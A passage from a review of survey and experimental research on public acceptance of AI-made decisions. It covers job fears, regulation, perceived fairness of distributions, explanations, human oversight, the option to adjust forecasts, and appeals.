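Fear for jobs has grown quickly. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who told Quinnipiac that AI would reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70%, and the share of employed people concerned that AI may make their own job obsolete rose from 21% to 30%. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), 28% of all adults were very or somewhat worried about losing their job or hours to AI. Since 30% of the sample did not work, that is about 40% of those who did. Annenberg's figure is probably higher than Quinnipiac's because it includes worry about losing hours, which is a smaller and more likely harm than a job becoming obsolete.

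CBS found that people who doubt that government policy will keep AI use appropriate are especially likely to expect job losses. This is a correlation, so distrust may lead people to expect job losses, or fear of job losses may lead them to distrust the government. Party affiliation could also explain both, since Democrats doubt the government more and, in Annenberg's data, 37% of them worried about their own work, compared with 21% of Republicans.

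Expecting job losses does not seem to make people trust AI's information less. That trust held steady while the expectation of job losses rose by 14 points. In Quinnipiac's poll, Generation Z was the most likely to expect fewer jobs, at 81%, yet trusted AI's information more than baby boomers did. However, CBS found young people somewhat less pessimistic about jobs than older ones, so the age pattern is uncertain. Job fears may still affect whether people accept AI decisions. Someone who thinks AI will put colleagues out of work has a reason to object when their employer uses it to screen applicants, even if it does this well.

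Some evidence suggests that people distrust AI partly because they lack control over it. Of 1,690 American adults in Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 48% worried about losing control over decisions that affect their lives, and in December 2025 YouGov found that 72% of British adults would not trust AI to act for them without their approval. Quinnipiac found that 80% would be unwilling to take a job in which an AI program was their direct supervisor and assigned their tasks and schedules. Yet Lee's participants thought an algorithm was as fair as a manager at assigning tasks and schedules. People may accept a machine that plans a shift but not one they have to answer to, or they may dislike the idea of an AI boss more than they would dislike having one. The experimental evidence comes from the 2020 study, in which being able to choose between an AI and a human doctor raised people's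 trust in the AI. That study gave people control over a single choice, and the effect may not carry over to a public office that offers no choice.

### When distrust favours the machine

Distrust of an institution can lower or raise acceptance of its AI, depending on the reason for the distrust. If people think a bank is out to cheat them, they will expect its software to cheat them too, because the bank chose it and set its goals. This kind of distrust lowers acceptance of both the human decision-maker and the AI, as the story about money and ethics did. But if people think the bank's staff are prejudiced or take bribes, they may prefer a machine that follows fixed rules.

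Two findings from earlier sections are consistent with the idea that distrust creates a preference for AI, but neither is firm evidence for it. People suspected human compliance officers more than AI ones, but Nyilasy and colleagues' attempt to manipulate suspicion was inconclusive. Racial and ethnic minorities approved of AI judges more than the majority did, but the two groups differ in much besides their experience of judges.

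The preference also seems to be limited. Two-thirds of Americans have little or no confidence in their government's ability to regulate AI, yet fewer than one in ten would let AI decide parole alone. General distrust of the state therefore doesn't seem to be enough to make people want machines in its place. However, people may trust parole boards more than AI regulators, which belong to a different part of government.

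### Would regulation raise trust?

Brookings' *Policy, not PR, will determine Gen Z's trust in AI* argues in its title that young people's trust in AI depends on what governments do. Demand for regulation is high. In a March Quinnipiac poll, 74% of Americans said the government is not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% a year earlier. In a May Fox News poll, 40% of registered voters called government action on AI regulation extremely urgent and another 37% called it very urgent. King's College London's *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest, study finds* reports that 66% of Britons back close regulation of AI firms even if it slows innovation.

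But people who want rules for AI may not trust it more once the rules exist, and they don't always want rules because they distrust it. In the European surveys that Lahiri cites, 84% agree that AI and robots need careful management and 62% view AI at work favourably, so many people must hold both opinions.

American opinion has a further problem, which is that people want more regulation from a government they do not expect to regulate well. If Quinnipiac's 74% and Pew's 67% describe the same population, the two groups must overlap by at least

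74 + 67 − 100 = 41%

At least two in five adults therefore think the government does too little and have little or no confidence that it can do the job. Some of them probably suspect that the industry will write the rules, and rules written that way are unlikely to reassure them. In a January poll of 1,800 people for Tech Oversight (2026), an advocacy group that campaigns against big tech companies, 61% said tech companies have too much influence in Washington, though the poll's questions may have encouraged people to agree.

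The change of government in 2025 offers a rough test of whether confidence in the regulator raises trust in AI, because Republicans' confidence rose while Democrats' fell. If it does, Republicans should now trust AI more than Democrats do. In Quinnipiac's poll, the two parties trusted information from AI about equally, though this could hide a gain if Republicans started out less trusting. Far more Democrats than Republicans were very concerned about AI, so confidence in the regulator might calm fears without making people readier to believe AI. But party loyalty alone could produce the same pattern, and the comparison doesn't show the effect of regulation itself.

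Comparing countries is not much more informative. Singapore, where 81% trust the government to regulate AI, also had comparatively high trust in AI in the Melbourne survey, but people there may trust institutions of all kinds. A better test would compare the same places before and after an AI law passes. In the Tech Oversight poll, 57% wanted American states to be free to pass their own AI laws. If some states pass strict laws and others pass none, pollsters with earlier data from both could check whether acceptance of AI-mediated decisions rises faster in the states with new laws.

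## How a fair or unfair outcome changes acceptance

People can trust the company that runs an AI and still refuse its decision because they think the outcome is unfair. To find out how often that happens, researchers first need to know which outcomes people consider fair. There are several rules for judging fairness, and they often conflict.

### Equity, equality and need

The best-known rule is equity. People who judge by it compare what they got for what they put in with what someone else got for what they put in, as Esch and colleagues describe it. An outcome is fair between A and B if

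A's outcome / A's input = B's outcome / B's input

Under the equity principle, someone who worked twice as long should earn twice as much. The main alternatives are equality, which gives everyone the same, and need, which gives most to whoever is worst off. In a 1975 paper cited in *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness* (2026), the psychologist Morton Deutsch argued that groups lean towards equity when they care most about productivity, equality when they care most about getting along, and need when they care most about their members' welfare.

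Suppose A earned 12 euros, 4 of them from a lucky coin toss, and B earned 4 euros by working. An AI may divide the 16 euros in any way.

| Split (A/B) | Rule it follows | Change for A | Change for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12/4 | Everyone keeps what they earned | 0 | 0 |
| 10/6 | Share only the luck | −2 | +2 |
| 8/8 | Equal shares | −4 | +4 |
| 2/14 | None | −10 | +10 |

If one person earns 8 through work and 4 through luck, and another earns 4 through work, the equity formula gives a 12/4 split when all earnings count as input (12/12 = 4/4). If luck doesn't count, the inputs are 8 and 4, and the split is 10.67/5.33. Experimental economists usually use a simpler version, in which people keep what they worked for and split the luck equally, which gives 10/6. Two people who believe in equity can therefore disagree about a split because they disagree about what counts as input. According to studies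 that Kandul, Hertweck and Leicht-Deobald (2026) review, people also share less with someone who lost money through their own choices than with someone who lost it by pure chance.

No rule leads to a 2/14 split if all anyone knows is what A and B earned. Need could justify it if B were about to lose their home, but the AI would have to know that.

The last two columns show how a favourable outcome differs from a fair one. The 2/14 split is the best of the four for B but the hardest to defend. A does better under 12/4 than under 8/8, although both follow a rule. A researcher who compares only people who did well with people who did badly is studying favourability, even if the questionnaire is labelled as measuring fairness.

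### Who should divide the money

In *Ruled by robots*, Chugunova and Luhan (2024) tested this kind of division with real money. Their 212 participants, nearly all students, came from a pool at the University of Hamburg. Apart from a few who served as decision-makers, everyone earned tokens by luck (100 for winning a coin toss), effort (100 for each of two grids in which they correctly counted the zeros within 15 seconds) and talent (100 for solving a pattern puzzle from an intelligence test). Nobody knew in advance the rate at which each task's tokens would convert to cash, so no task looked more important than the others.

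The researchers then paired participants, showed them what both had earned, and asked whether a human or an algorithm should redistribute the tokens. If the paired participants disagreed, one of their choices was picked at random. The human was another participant, who received a flat 10 euros and simple instructions to make a fair decision. The researchers had asked 506 people in Britain and Germany what a fair division would be, and the algorithm copied their judgements. For example, when one player had 100 effort tokens and the other had none, 76.48% of those people left the tokens where they were, so the algorithm had a 76.48% chance of doing the same.

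Participants chose the algorithm 733 times out of 1,152 (64%). Each of the 192 participants chose six times, with a different partner each time, so the choices are not independent. But even if the sample is treated as only 192 observations, 64% is almost four standard errors above 50%.

Fear of a biased human does not seem to explain the preference for the algorithm. Participants had each picked a favourite from two paintings, a trivial choice, but one known to make people favour others who chose the same. The researchers revealed these choices to some groups, so that a human decision-maker could favour players who shared their taste. People chose the algorithm about as often when a human might favour them (63%) as when a human might favour their partner (65%). This is only weak evidence against the idea that people turn to machines to escape prejudice, because a shared taste in paintings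 is very different from racism or bribery.

After all six rounds, participants saw each division and rated how satisfied they were with it and how fair it was, both on seven-point scales. The table shows how much each feature changed the ratings when the other features were held constant.

| Feature of the decision | Satisfaction | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| The division followed no fairness rule | −0.78 | −1.38 |
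| The participant lost tokens overall | −0.52 | −0.90 |
| A human made the decision | +0.25 | +0.24 |

Most people wanted the algorithm but liked its decisions slightly less than a human's. The evidence for this gap in satisfaction is stronger than the evidence for a gap in perceived fairness. In a working paper on the same project, Chugunova and Luhan (2022) reported that participants found the two kinds of decision equally fair. The 2024 article includes an analysis that adds 134 people who had no say in whether a human or an algorithm decided, and the fairness gap in that analysis is only 0.12 points and indistinguishable from zero.

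Participants marked a division down heavily when it followed none of the four rules that Chugunova and Luhan recognised: keep everything, share only luck, share luck and talent, or share everything. A division did this if, for example, it shared what someone had worked for but let the winner of the coin toss keep the prize. Participants did not mark a division down for following a rule other than their own.

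The algorithm made such divisions 13% of the time and humans 3% of the time, because the algorithm decided each task separately. Suppose half the people surveyed would share everything and half would share nothing. Each person is consistent. But an algorithm that draws a separate answer for luck, effort and talent can produce eight combinations, all equally likely, and only four of them follow a rule. The other four would make no sense to anyone, including the people it copied. A program that picked one person at random and followed all of that person's answers would avoid this problem.

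Chugunova and Luhan found that participants reacted the same way to inconsistency whether it came from a human or the algorithm. This appears to contradict the double standard in the 2015 forecasting experiments, but the study had too few ratings of inconsistent human decisions to reveal a moderate double standard. Humans made little more than a third of the decisions, and an inconsistency rate of 3% would give only about a dozen such ratings.

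The ratings also suggest that participants could tell a favourable outcome from a fair one. Losing 50 talent tokens would lower a player's satisfaction by about 1.2 points (0.52 + 50 × 0.0143), more than a division that followed no rule would. But the loss lowered fairness ratings by about 0.9 points, while a division that followed no rule lowered them by 1.4.

The 64% may not apply to AI in general. Participants chose between one unknown student and a program that drew on several hundred people's ideas of a fair split, so some may have preferred the judgment of many people to that of one. Chugunova and Luhan found that people who dislike risk were no more likely to choose the algorithm, which is some evidence against that explanation. The average payment was under 9 euros, and participants could not choose an expert instead. Americans in the Rutgers survey were much less willing to leave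 decisions about jobs and parole to AI.

### Leaving a moral choice to AI

The students in Hamburg had decisions made about them, whereas *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) reports two experiments, with 5,639 participants in total, on people who had to decide about others. Each participant chose between two donations to charities that protect young children, either $5 for a mosquito net for one child, which the researchers had preselected, or $7 for vitamin A supplements for seven children. The researchers paid out the chosen donation for one participant in ten. Before choosing, participants could hand the decision over to another participant or to an AI, depending on the group they had been randomly assigned to.

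In the first experiment, with 800 people, mostly students, 17% handed the choice to the AI and 6.75% to the human. In the second, with samples chosen to resemble the German and American populations, 28% handed it to the AI and 18% to the human. Most people in every group kept the decision, but those who gave it up preferred the AI to a stranger.

People who delegated to the AI gave different reasons from those who delegated to a human. In the first experiment, 44% of those who chose the AI said it would decide better, while only 4% of those who chose the human gave that reason. Wanting to hand over responsibility was the reason for 19% of those who chose the AI and 44% of those who chose the human.

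Hüholt and Szech suspected that some of the faith in AI was an excuse, so in the second experiment they made the donation real for some participants and hypothetical for others. Among people who could delegate to the AI, those facing a real choice rated its ability to make such decisions at 2.81 out of 5, and those facing a hypothetical one rated it at 2.63. Among people who could delegate only to a human, both ratings were 2.47. The 0.18-point difference is consistent with people talking themselves into believing in the AI once they had a use for it, but it is small, and people with a real choice may also have thought harder about the question.

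If wanting to use an AI improves people's opinion of it, some of the link between high ratings and acceptance in fairness research comes from acceptance raising the ratings.

The experiment gives no evidence on whether people accept an AI's decision about themselves. Participants neither gained nor lost by the donation, and those who delegated never learned which charity got the money. People who make a decision and people affected by it can have opposite preferences. Hüholt and Szech cite a study of fictional layoffs by Freisinger and Schneider, in which decision-makers were drawn to AI because it relieved them of responsibility, while the people affected preferred a human.

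### Getting what one asked for

In the German vignettes described in the first section, it was random whether Esch and colleagues' 929 participants got their preferred option. The next table shows how much getting it raised each rating. The last column divides the effect by the length of the scale, because one scale was longer than the others.

| Rating | Scale | Effect | 95% interval | Share of scale |
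|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributive fairness | 1–5 | 1.44 | 1.36 to 1.52 | 36% |
| Procedural fairness | 1–5 | 0.83 | 0.77 to 0.89 | 21% |
| Acceptance | 1–5 | 0.69 | 0.62 to 0.75 | 17% |
| Trust | 1–5 | 0.65 | 0.59 to 0.71 | 16% |
| Intention to use | 1–7 | 0.86 | 0.77 to 0.96 | 14% |

These effects are large. How mechanical or human the task seemed also mattered, but much less. Participants who saw a task as one standard deviation more mechanical than average gave ratings about 0.1 points higher.

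The researchers also randomly varied how much they explained. Some participants got no explanation, some got two sentences on the factors the AI had weighed, and some got a description of the optimisation, a diagram of a neural network and a table of what everybody had asked for. Esch and colleagues assessed the effect with Bayes factors, which here are the likelihood of the results if the effect exists divided by their likelihood if it does not. Every Bayes factor for transparency was 0.003 or less, so the results were at least 300 times as likely if these explanations made no difference. None of the explanations told participants why they in particular had missed out, which may be what people most want to know.

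Esch and colleagues conclude that the outcome is the strongest influence on how people judge an AI. That is true of the influences they tested, but they varied whether the outcome was favourable, not whether it was fair. Participants knew what they had asked for and what they got, but not what any other individual had contributed, needed or received, so they could not have applied equity, equality or need. They rated distributive fairness 1.44 points higher when they got what they had asked for, and they had almost no other information on which to base that rating. They also rated the procedure 0.83 points fairer when they got what they had asked for, although the procedure was the same either way.

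The figures still put a rough ceiling on how much perceived fairness could matter. Suppose that a good outcome raised acceptance only by making the decision seem fairer. Then 1.44 points of fairness produced 0.69 points of acceptance, so one point of fairness is worth

0.69 / 1.44 ≈ 0.48 points of acceptance

People presumably also accept a good outcome because they like it. If so, that accounts for some of the 0.69, and the true figure is below 0.48 and could be zero. The calculation assumes everyone responds alike, so it gives only a rough idea of the size of the effect.

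The 2020 experiment on online workers varied both the participant's own result and the fairness of the algorithm's errors. Participants rated the algorithm fairer when it had passed them, and this effect was larger than that of the biased errors. This suggests that people's own results can affect how they judge the treatment of others. For that reason, *I think this is fair* (2025), which asked people to choose and rank fairness standards for a credit-rating AI, never told participants their own ratings.

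Vignettes don't show whether the use of AI itself would matter if the result were real. Esch, Fares and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Decision Making*, tested this in 39 courses at a German university, where students needed topics for presentations or projects. In randomly chosen courses, the lecturer announced that an AI would allocate the topics. In the others, lecturers said they would do it themselves, then paused for two or three minutes to make this believable. In fact, the same matching program, which was not really AI, allocated the topics in every course. Half of the courses were also told that the process was fair.

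The 329 students in the analysis rated the AI and the lecturer almost identically. On a five-point scale, overall fairness averaged 3.78 for the AI and 3.79 for the lecturer when the lecturer had called the process fair, and 3.66 and 3.77 otherwise. The Bayes factors for fairness, trust, satisfaction and outrage ranged from 0.18 to 0.27, which is moderate evidence that the decision-maker made no difference. The data were roughly four to six times as likely if it made no difference as if it did. Where lecturers had said nothing about fairness, trust averaged 3.72 for the AI and 4.13 for the human, a gap of about a third of a standard deviation. The test of whether this gap depended on what the lecturer said was inconclusive.

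Students who thought their topic was favourable gave much better ratings on everything. Unlike in the vignettes, though, favourability was not randomly assigned. The students rated it themselves in the same survey, so a good mood could have raised all of a student's ratings. The program also matched students to topics they had ranked, so probably few got one they hated. Esch and colleagues suggest that universities can use AI for such allocations without fearing students' reactions. This seems right for presentation topics but should not be extended to degree results.

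### Which groups an algorithm should favour

When people have nothing to gain or lose, their answers come closer to a judgement of fairness alone. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025), in *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, asked 1,193 Americans, recruited online, about an algorithm that recommended either whom to interview for a job or which defendants to release on bail. Participants read one of four versions, assigned at random:

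- The algorithm was equally likely to recommend similar people, whatever group they belonged to.
- Among similar people, it was more likely to recommend those from groups that had suffered discrimination.
- Among similar people, it was more likely to recommend those from groups that had been favoured.
- Nothing about groups.

Participants then rated the algorithm's fairness and said how much they trusted, supported or opposed it. The version they read accounted for 17% of the variation in support for the hiring algorithm and 20% for the bail algorithm, excluding variation due to the other factors in the experiment. Psychologists conventionally call anything above 14% a large effect.

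Both liberals and conservatives supported an algorithm that treated groups equally more than one they knew nothing about. Almost everyone condemned favouring the privileged, but opinion divided over favouring disadvantaged groups. For hiring, average support for it fell between support for equal treatment and support for favouring the privileged, and more liberal participants supported it more. For bail, participants on average disliked it as much as favouring the privileged, but participants who were not White rated it higher than White participants did.

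All sides in this argument could be applying equity. Two applicants with the same CV have the same input if only the CV counts, but if one had to overcome discrimination to get it, that person arguably put in more. Lima and colleagues similarly propose that people disagree about the algorithms because they disagree about who is disadvantaged. In support, they found that liberals named more groups as marginalised and that, in the bail experiment, White participants were less likely to name racial minorities. These findings are correlations. When the researchers tried to change minds by telling some participants about past discrimination, it made no detectable difference.

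People also disagree about how to measure equal treatment. Kandul and colleagues invented an employment agency that uses a model's predictions to give out places on a job-coaching programme. The model was nearly as accurate for Black job seekers as for White ones, with 72% and 77% of its predictions correct, a gap of 5 points. But the same decisions gave places to 67% of Black job seekers and 88% of White ones, a gap of 21 points.

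Earlier studies that Kandul and colleagues review found no single favourite among fairness measures. In a study of bail decisions, a slim majority wanted the algorithm to wrongly label people as risky equally often in each group. In another study, on predicting crime and cancer, people's choices mostly fitted the simplest measure, the same rate of positive predictions for each group. In Kandul's own experiment, participants who had first thought about who would benefit from coaching and who deserved it chose different measures from those who had not. Many people probably have no settled opinion on which statistic an algorithm should equalise, and form one when a researcher asks.

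People also consider why an AI's accuracy differs between groups. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (2026), Tong, Jung and colleagues showed 85 people several versions of an AI that detects cancer in two groups, called Race A and Race B. Participants thought the fairest system was equally accurate for both races when they had no information about how well separate models did for each race, or learned that those models did equally well. When they learned that the separate models differed in accuracy, for example 88% for Race A and 78% for Race B, they tended to judge a single system for both races fairer if it kept that difference.

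That preference is strange if taken literally, because one alternative was 88% for both races, which would have helped Race B without making Race A worse off. Participants may have doubted that this was achievable, or taken the gap between the races as a sign that cancer is harder to detect in Race B. Many were also not typical of the public, because Tong and colleagues recruited through an engineering department, student housing and online groups for data scientists, and patients of Race B might choose differently.

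### Does perceived fairness cause acceptance?

The experiments show how a fair or unfair outcome changes acceptance only to the extent that they varied fairness itself and then measured acceptance or something like it. The table lists what each one did.

| Experiment | What chance decided | Closest measure of acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Esch and colleagues, 929 adults | Whether participants got what they wanted; how much explanation they saw | Accepting the decision; intending to use the AI |
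| Esch and colleagues, 329 students | Whether students heard that an AI or a lecturer decided; whether the lecturer called it fair | Trust and satisfaction |
| Chugunova and Luhan | In part, whether the division followed a rule | Choosing the algorithm, before seeing any division |
| Lima and colleagues | Which groups the algorithm favoured | Supporting or opposing the algorithm |
| Hüholt and Szech | Whether the delegate was an AI or a human; whether the donation was real | Handing over the decision |

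The best evidence that fairness matters comes from Lima and colleagues. They changed how an algorithm distributes interviews or bail, and support for it changed among people who would receive neither, so self-interest can hardly explain the result. Something other than fairness may have caused it, though. An algorithm that favours one group may also seem inaccurate, and its ratings for objectivity did fall. Treating similar people alike is also as much about consistent procedure as about who gets what, so the experiment doesn't show that distributive justice alone caused the effect. Finally, supporting an algorithm in a survey has no consequences for the respondent.

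Chugunova and Luhan's data come close to a randomized test of fairness when money is at stake. The algorithm chose its answers at random, so whether a player faced a division that followed a rule was largely luck. Divisions that followed no rule lowered satisfaction by 0.78 points, even after the researchers allowed for what each player had won or lost. The data don't show whether these divisions also lowered acceptance of the algorithm, because participants made all six choices of decision-maker before they saw any results.

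The evidence is stronger for favourable outcomes. Esch and colleagues' vignettes leave little doubt that people say they accept an AI's decision more readily when it gives them what they want. Participants also rated these decisions as fairer, but that does not show that fairness caused the acceptance, for the reasons given in the first section.

Together, the experiments indicate that an unfair distribution makes people like and support an algorithm less, even when they lose nothing by it. They would probably then refuse its decisions about themselves, but this is unproven, and the size of the effect is unknown.

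A small change to the Hamburg experiment could settle much of this. Suppose B earned 4 euros by working, A has 12, and the algorithm moves 2 from A to B. If 4 of A's euros came from a coin toss, the resulting 10/6 split follows a rule, because both keep what they worked for and share the coin-toss money equally. If A worked for all 12, the split follows no rule, though some people might defend it as a compromise. B gains the same amount and ends with the same sum either way, so only the fairness of the division differs. The researchers could then ask both A and B whether to keep the algorithm for the next round or switch to a human, with that round's earnings at stake.

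The nearest thing to evidence about behavior is a field experiment in a warehouse of the Chinese company Alibaba, which Chugunova and Luhan describe in a 2022 paper. Workers picked goods from shelves using lists from either a computer terminal or a manager. Those who got their lists from the computer thought the assignment was fairer, and they picked almost 20% more efficiently. This gain is strong evidence that the source of a decision can change how people respond to it at work. The explanation that fairness caused the gain rests on the workers' own ratings, though, and they may also have worked faster because getting a list from a terminal takes less time than getting one from a manager.

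## How explanation, human review and appeal change acceptance

An organisation that turns someone down can give reasons, have a human make or check the decision, let someone adjust the AI's answer, or offer an appeal. Researchers have tested all of these. Some measured how fair a decision seemed, and others measured whether people relied on the AI or chose it. A change that improves one of these measures often has no effect on another.

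### Giving reasons

In the German vignettes on work tasks and kindergarten places, general explanations of how the AI worked made no difference to acceptance. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, tested reasons that referred to the person's own case. They showed 4,250 German adults three official decisions in random order: one on an asylum seeker's request to move nearer to his sister, one on a mother's application for a bilingual daycare place, and one on a student's application for a master's programme. Some participants saw letters signed by an official, and the others saw unsigned letters stating that the decision was entirely automated.

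Each participant also saw one of five levels of explanation. They rated the fairness of the decision and of the applicant's treatment from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged the two ratings. The table shows how many points each explanation added over giving no reason, and how much fairer an official's decision still seemed than an automated one. The examples come from the daycare letter, but the figures cover all three decisions.

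| Reason given | Gain, official | Gain, automated | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.58 |
| Empty: the office followed the applicable regulations | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.68 |
| Rule: places depend on the capacity of the chosen centres | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Rule and cause: the chosen centres have no free place | 0.82 | 1.21 | 0.19 |
| Rule and alternative: centres further away might have had one | 0.74 | 1.10 | 0.21 |

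Reasons about the individual case helped most. They helped the automated decision more than the official's, which cut the gap between the two by about two-thirds. This may be because a specific reason counters the belief that a machine treats everyone as an average case, but Henning and Langenbach did not test this. In the daycare story, participants preferred an explanation that gave the cause to one that gave the alternative, perhaps because telling a mother she should have looked further away sounds like blaming her.

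The participants were reading a stranger's letter, and all the specific reasons were sensible. A mother who learned that the city had ranked her last because of her postcode might well think the decision less fair than if she had been given no explanation.

Explanations have had much less effect on how people use an AI's advice. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension among eleven products, with a bonus for good results. Participants then saw a portfolio recommended by an AI, either aggressive or conservative, and could revise their own. Half also read a short paragraph explaining the recommended portfolio's balance of risk and return.

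On a scale where the conservative portfolio is 0 and the aggressive one is 1, the final choices of people who saw the aggressive advice averaged 0.37 higher than those of people who saw the conservative advice. The paragraph of explanation made no detectable difference. The researchers ran the experiment in spring 2024 with the chatbots of the time, so the 0.37 figure may be out of date.

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* reports a similar null result. Participants forecast hourly bike rentals and could choose to rely on a statistical model. Among those who saw charts of how temperature, time of day and other factors affected the model's forecasts, 63.9% chose the model, compared with 60.2% of those who saw no charts. But only 180 people made the choice, so the margin of error on the difference is about 14 points, and the experiment may have missed a moderate effect.

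Unlike the best German reasons, neither the paragraph nor the charts referred to the participant's own situation. *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Yurrita, 2023) argues that researchers should stop treating explanations as ends in themselves and study them together with people's right to contest a decision. By that standard, the daycare letter that gives a cause is a good one because the mother can ask the centres whether they really were full, while a letter about applicable regulations gives her nothing to check.

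### A human who decides or checks

*Assessing and Suing an Algorithm* (Treyger, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), from the American research organisation RAND, reports the largest experiment on replacing a human decision-maker with AI. The researchers gave 5,000 Americans two stories. In one, an employer rejected a well-qualified applicant after assessing a CV and a video interview. In the other, a state agency wrongly flagged an eligible person's unemployment claim as possible fraud and denied it. For each story, the researchers chose at random whether an AI algorithm or human staff had made the assessment. The table shows the percentage of participants who agreed with each criticism.

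| Criticism of the process | Hiring, AI | Hiring, human | Benefits, AI | Benefits, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair | 65 | 23 | 70 | 42 |
| May be inaccurate | 80 | 60 | 72 | 56 |
| Not transparent | 60 | 51 | 60 | 46 |
| May be biased | 55 | 53 | 47 | 44 |

People judged the AI much more harshly than human staff for the same refusal. They also rated it less transparent, although both versions described the assessment in almost the same words, so some of the perceived opacity seems to come from assumptions about machines. The AI and the human staff got similar ratings on bias, and when the researchers later asked which makes less biased decisions in general, a slight majority chose AI. The gap for benefits is somewhat inflated, because 74% of people who had already read about an AI rejecting the job applicant called the second AI unfair, against 65% of those who had not.

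Most organisations would rather keep the AI and add a human supervisor than replace it with human staff, and many people in the polls say they want something close to this. In a 2023 lending experiment by Mireia Yurrita and colleagues, the chance to contest the decision affected how fair the process seemed, but a human supervisor had no detectable effect. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) takes this as a sign that the presence of oversight alone may not be enough. However, Henning and Langenbach cite a 2023 study in which more human oversight made automated public decisions seem fairer. People may care more about what the human can do than about whether one is present.

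### The power to adjust the result

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested how much control people need before they will use an imperfect algorithm. In one experiment, 288 people predicted how 20 real American high school students had ranked on a maths test, with a bonus for accuracy. They could use forecasts from a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

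When people had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all, 32% chose the model. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it. In a second experiment, with 816 online workers, the researchers varied how much adjustment they allowed.

| Largest adjustment allowed | Chose the model |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| 2 percentiles | 68% |
| 5 percentiles | 71% |
| 10 percentiles | 71% |

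The option to adjust a forecast by 2 percentiles was almost as attractive as the option to adjust it by 10, although a change of 2 can barely improve a forecast that is typically wrong by 17.5 percentiles. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some control but care little about the amount. In a third experiment, people who had been able to adjust the model were more satisfied with the process and more likely to choose an algorithm for later forecasts.

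In a supplementary study, people also preferred another participant's forecasts when they could modify them, so the preference is not specific to machines. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) lists a desire for agency among the causes of algorithm aversion, and the supplementary study suggests that this desire would make people wary of any adviser they had to obey.

Later work has also found that people are more likely to choose a model if they can adjust it. In the bike-rental experiment, 51.1% chose a model they could not change, while 73.9% chose one they could adjust by up to 50 bikes. This 23-point increase matches the one among online workers and is about half the increase in the original laboratory study.

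Whether adjusting makes the forecasts better is a separate matter. People who adjust a good model usually make it worse, but people who refuse to use it do worse still. Suppose the model's average error is m, people's own average error is h, and adjusting adds d to the model's error. If a share p₀ of people use a fixed model and a larger share p₁ use an adjustable one, allowing adjustments reduces the overall error when

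(p₁ − p₀) × (h − m) > p₁ × d

With the bike-rental shares, adjustment does more good than harm if d is smaller than (0.739 − 0.511) / 0.739, or about 31%, of the model's advantage over people. Both research teams found that people who could adjust the model made smaller errors overall.

In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) gave a maths-test prediction task to 292 people in Zurich, mostly students. Participants chose between a recommendation from an algorithm and one from another person, knowing that the two were equally accurate on average. They picked the algorithm 66% of the time when they had to submit the recommendation unchanged, and 7 percentage points more often when they could adjust it. But their adjustments made the predictions less accurate. Because the person's recommendations were as accurate as the algorithm's, getting more people to choose the algorithm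 couldn't make up for that loss of accuracy.

These experiments are about people who use an algorithm for their own tasks, such as loan officers or doctors. A loan applicant cannot raise her own score by two points, so the closest thing she has to control is an appeal.

### Appeals

In the RAND experiment, people who thought the benefits decision unfair were a little more likely to say they would file a complaint or appeal if an AI had made it (87%) than if officials had (80%). Because so many more people thought the AI's decision unfair, the practical difference would be larger. Multiplying the shares gives

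AI: 0.70 × 0.87 ≈ 61% of everyone
Officials: 0.415 × 0.80 ≈ 33% of everyone

If people did what they said, an agency that automated its refusals would face nearly twice as many appeals from people who felt wronged, and would have to set aside some of its savings to handle them. Far fewer people said they would act on the hiring decision, where the story didn't make clear that anyone had made a mistake.

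People also care about how an appeal works. In a 2022 study by Henrietta Lyons and colleagues, rejected borrowers cared more about the type and speed of the review than about who carried it out.

Psychologists have long disagreed about why people want a say in decisions about them. John Thibaut and Laurens Walker argued in 1975 that people want to influence the outcome. Allan Lind and Tom Tyler later argued that a fair procedure also shows people that the authority respects them. In support, Lind and colleagues found in 1990 that letting people speak made a decision seem fairer even when they spoke too late to change it.

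### Do job seekers value procedure for its own sake?

If applicants want an appeal only because it corrects mistakes, they should want it more when the system makes more mistakes. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) tested this in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* with a conjoint experiment on 1,919 American job seekers recruited through Prolific, an online research platform. Three-quarters said an AI had already evaluated them.

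Eight times, each participant saw two hiring systems and chose which one they would rather have evaluate them. The systems varied at random in six features:

- who decides: the AI alone, a human choosing among applicants the AI has let through, or a human whom the AI advises
- the share of qualified applicants the system wrongly rejects: 10%, 20% or 30%
- whether applicants get a meaningful explanation
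- whether they can ask for a human evaluation from the start (an opt-out)
- whether a human will look again after a rejection (an appeal)
- whether an independent auditor checks the system for bias

In one pairing, System A let the AI decide alone, wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants and gave no explanation. In System B, a human made the decision with advice from the AI and applicants got an explanation, but the system wrongly rejected 30% of qualified applicants. Both offered an opt-out and an appeal, and neither had an audit.

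The middle column of the table shows how many percentage points each feature added to the chance that people chose a system, averaged over the other features. The last column shows how much that effect changed when the rate of wrongful rejections rose from 10% to 30%, with its 90% interval.

| Feature | Effect on choice | Change in effect as errors rose |
|---|---|---|
| Human decides (both versions together) | +27.2 | −4.6 (−6.7 to −2.5) |
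| Appeal | +15.6 | +0.1 (−2.0 to 2.2) |
| Opt-out | +12.9 | +0.5 (−1.6 to 2.6) |
| Explanation | +12.8 | +1.0 (−1.1 to 3.0) |
| Bias audit | +6.8 | +1.2 (−0.9 to 3.2) |

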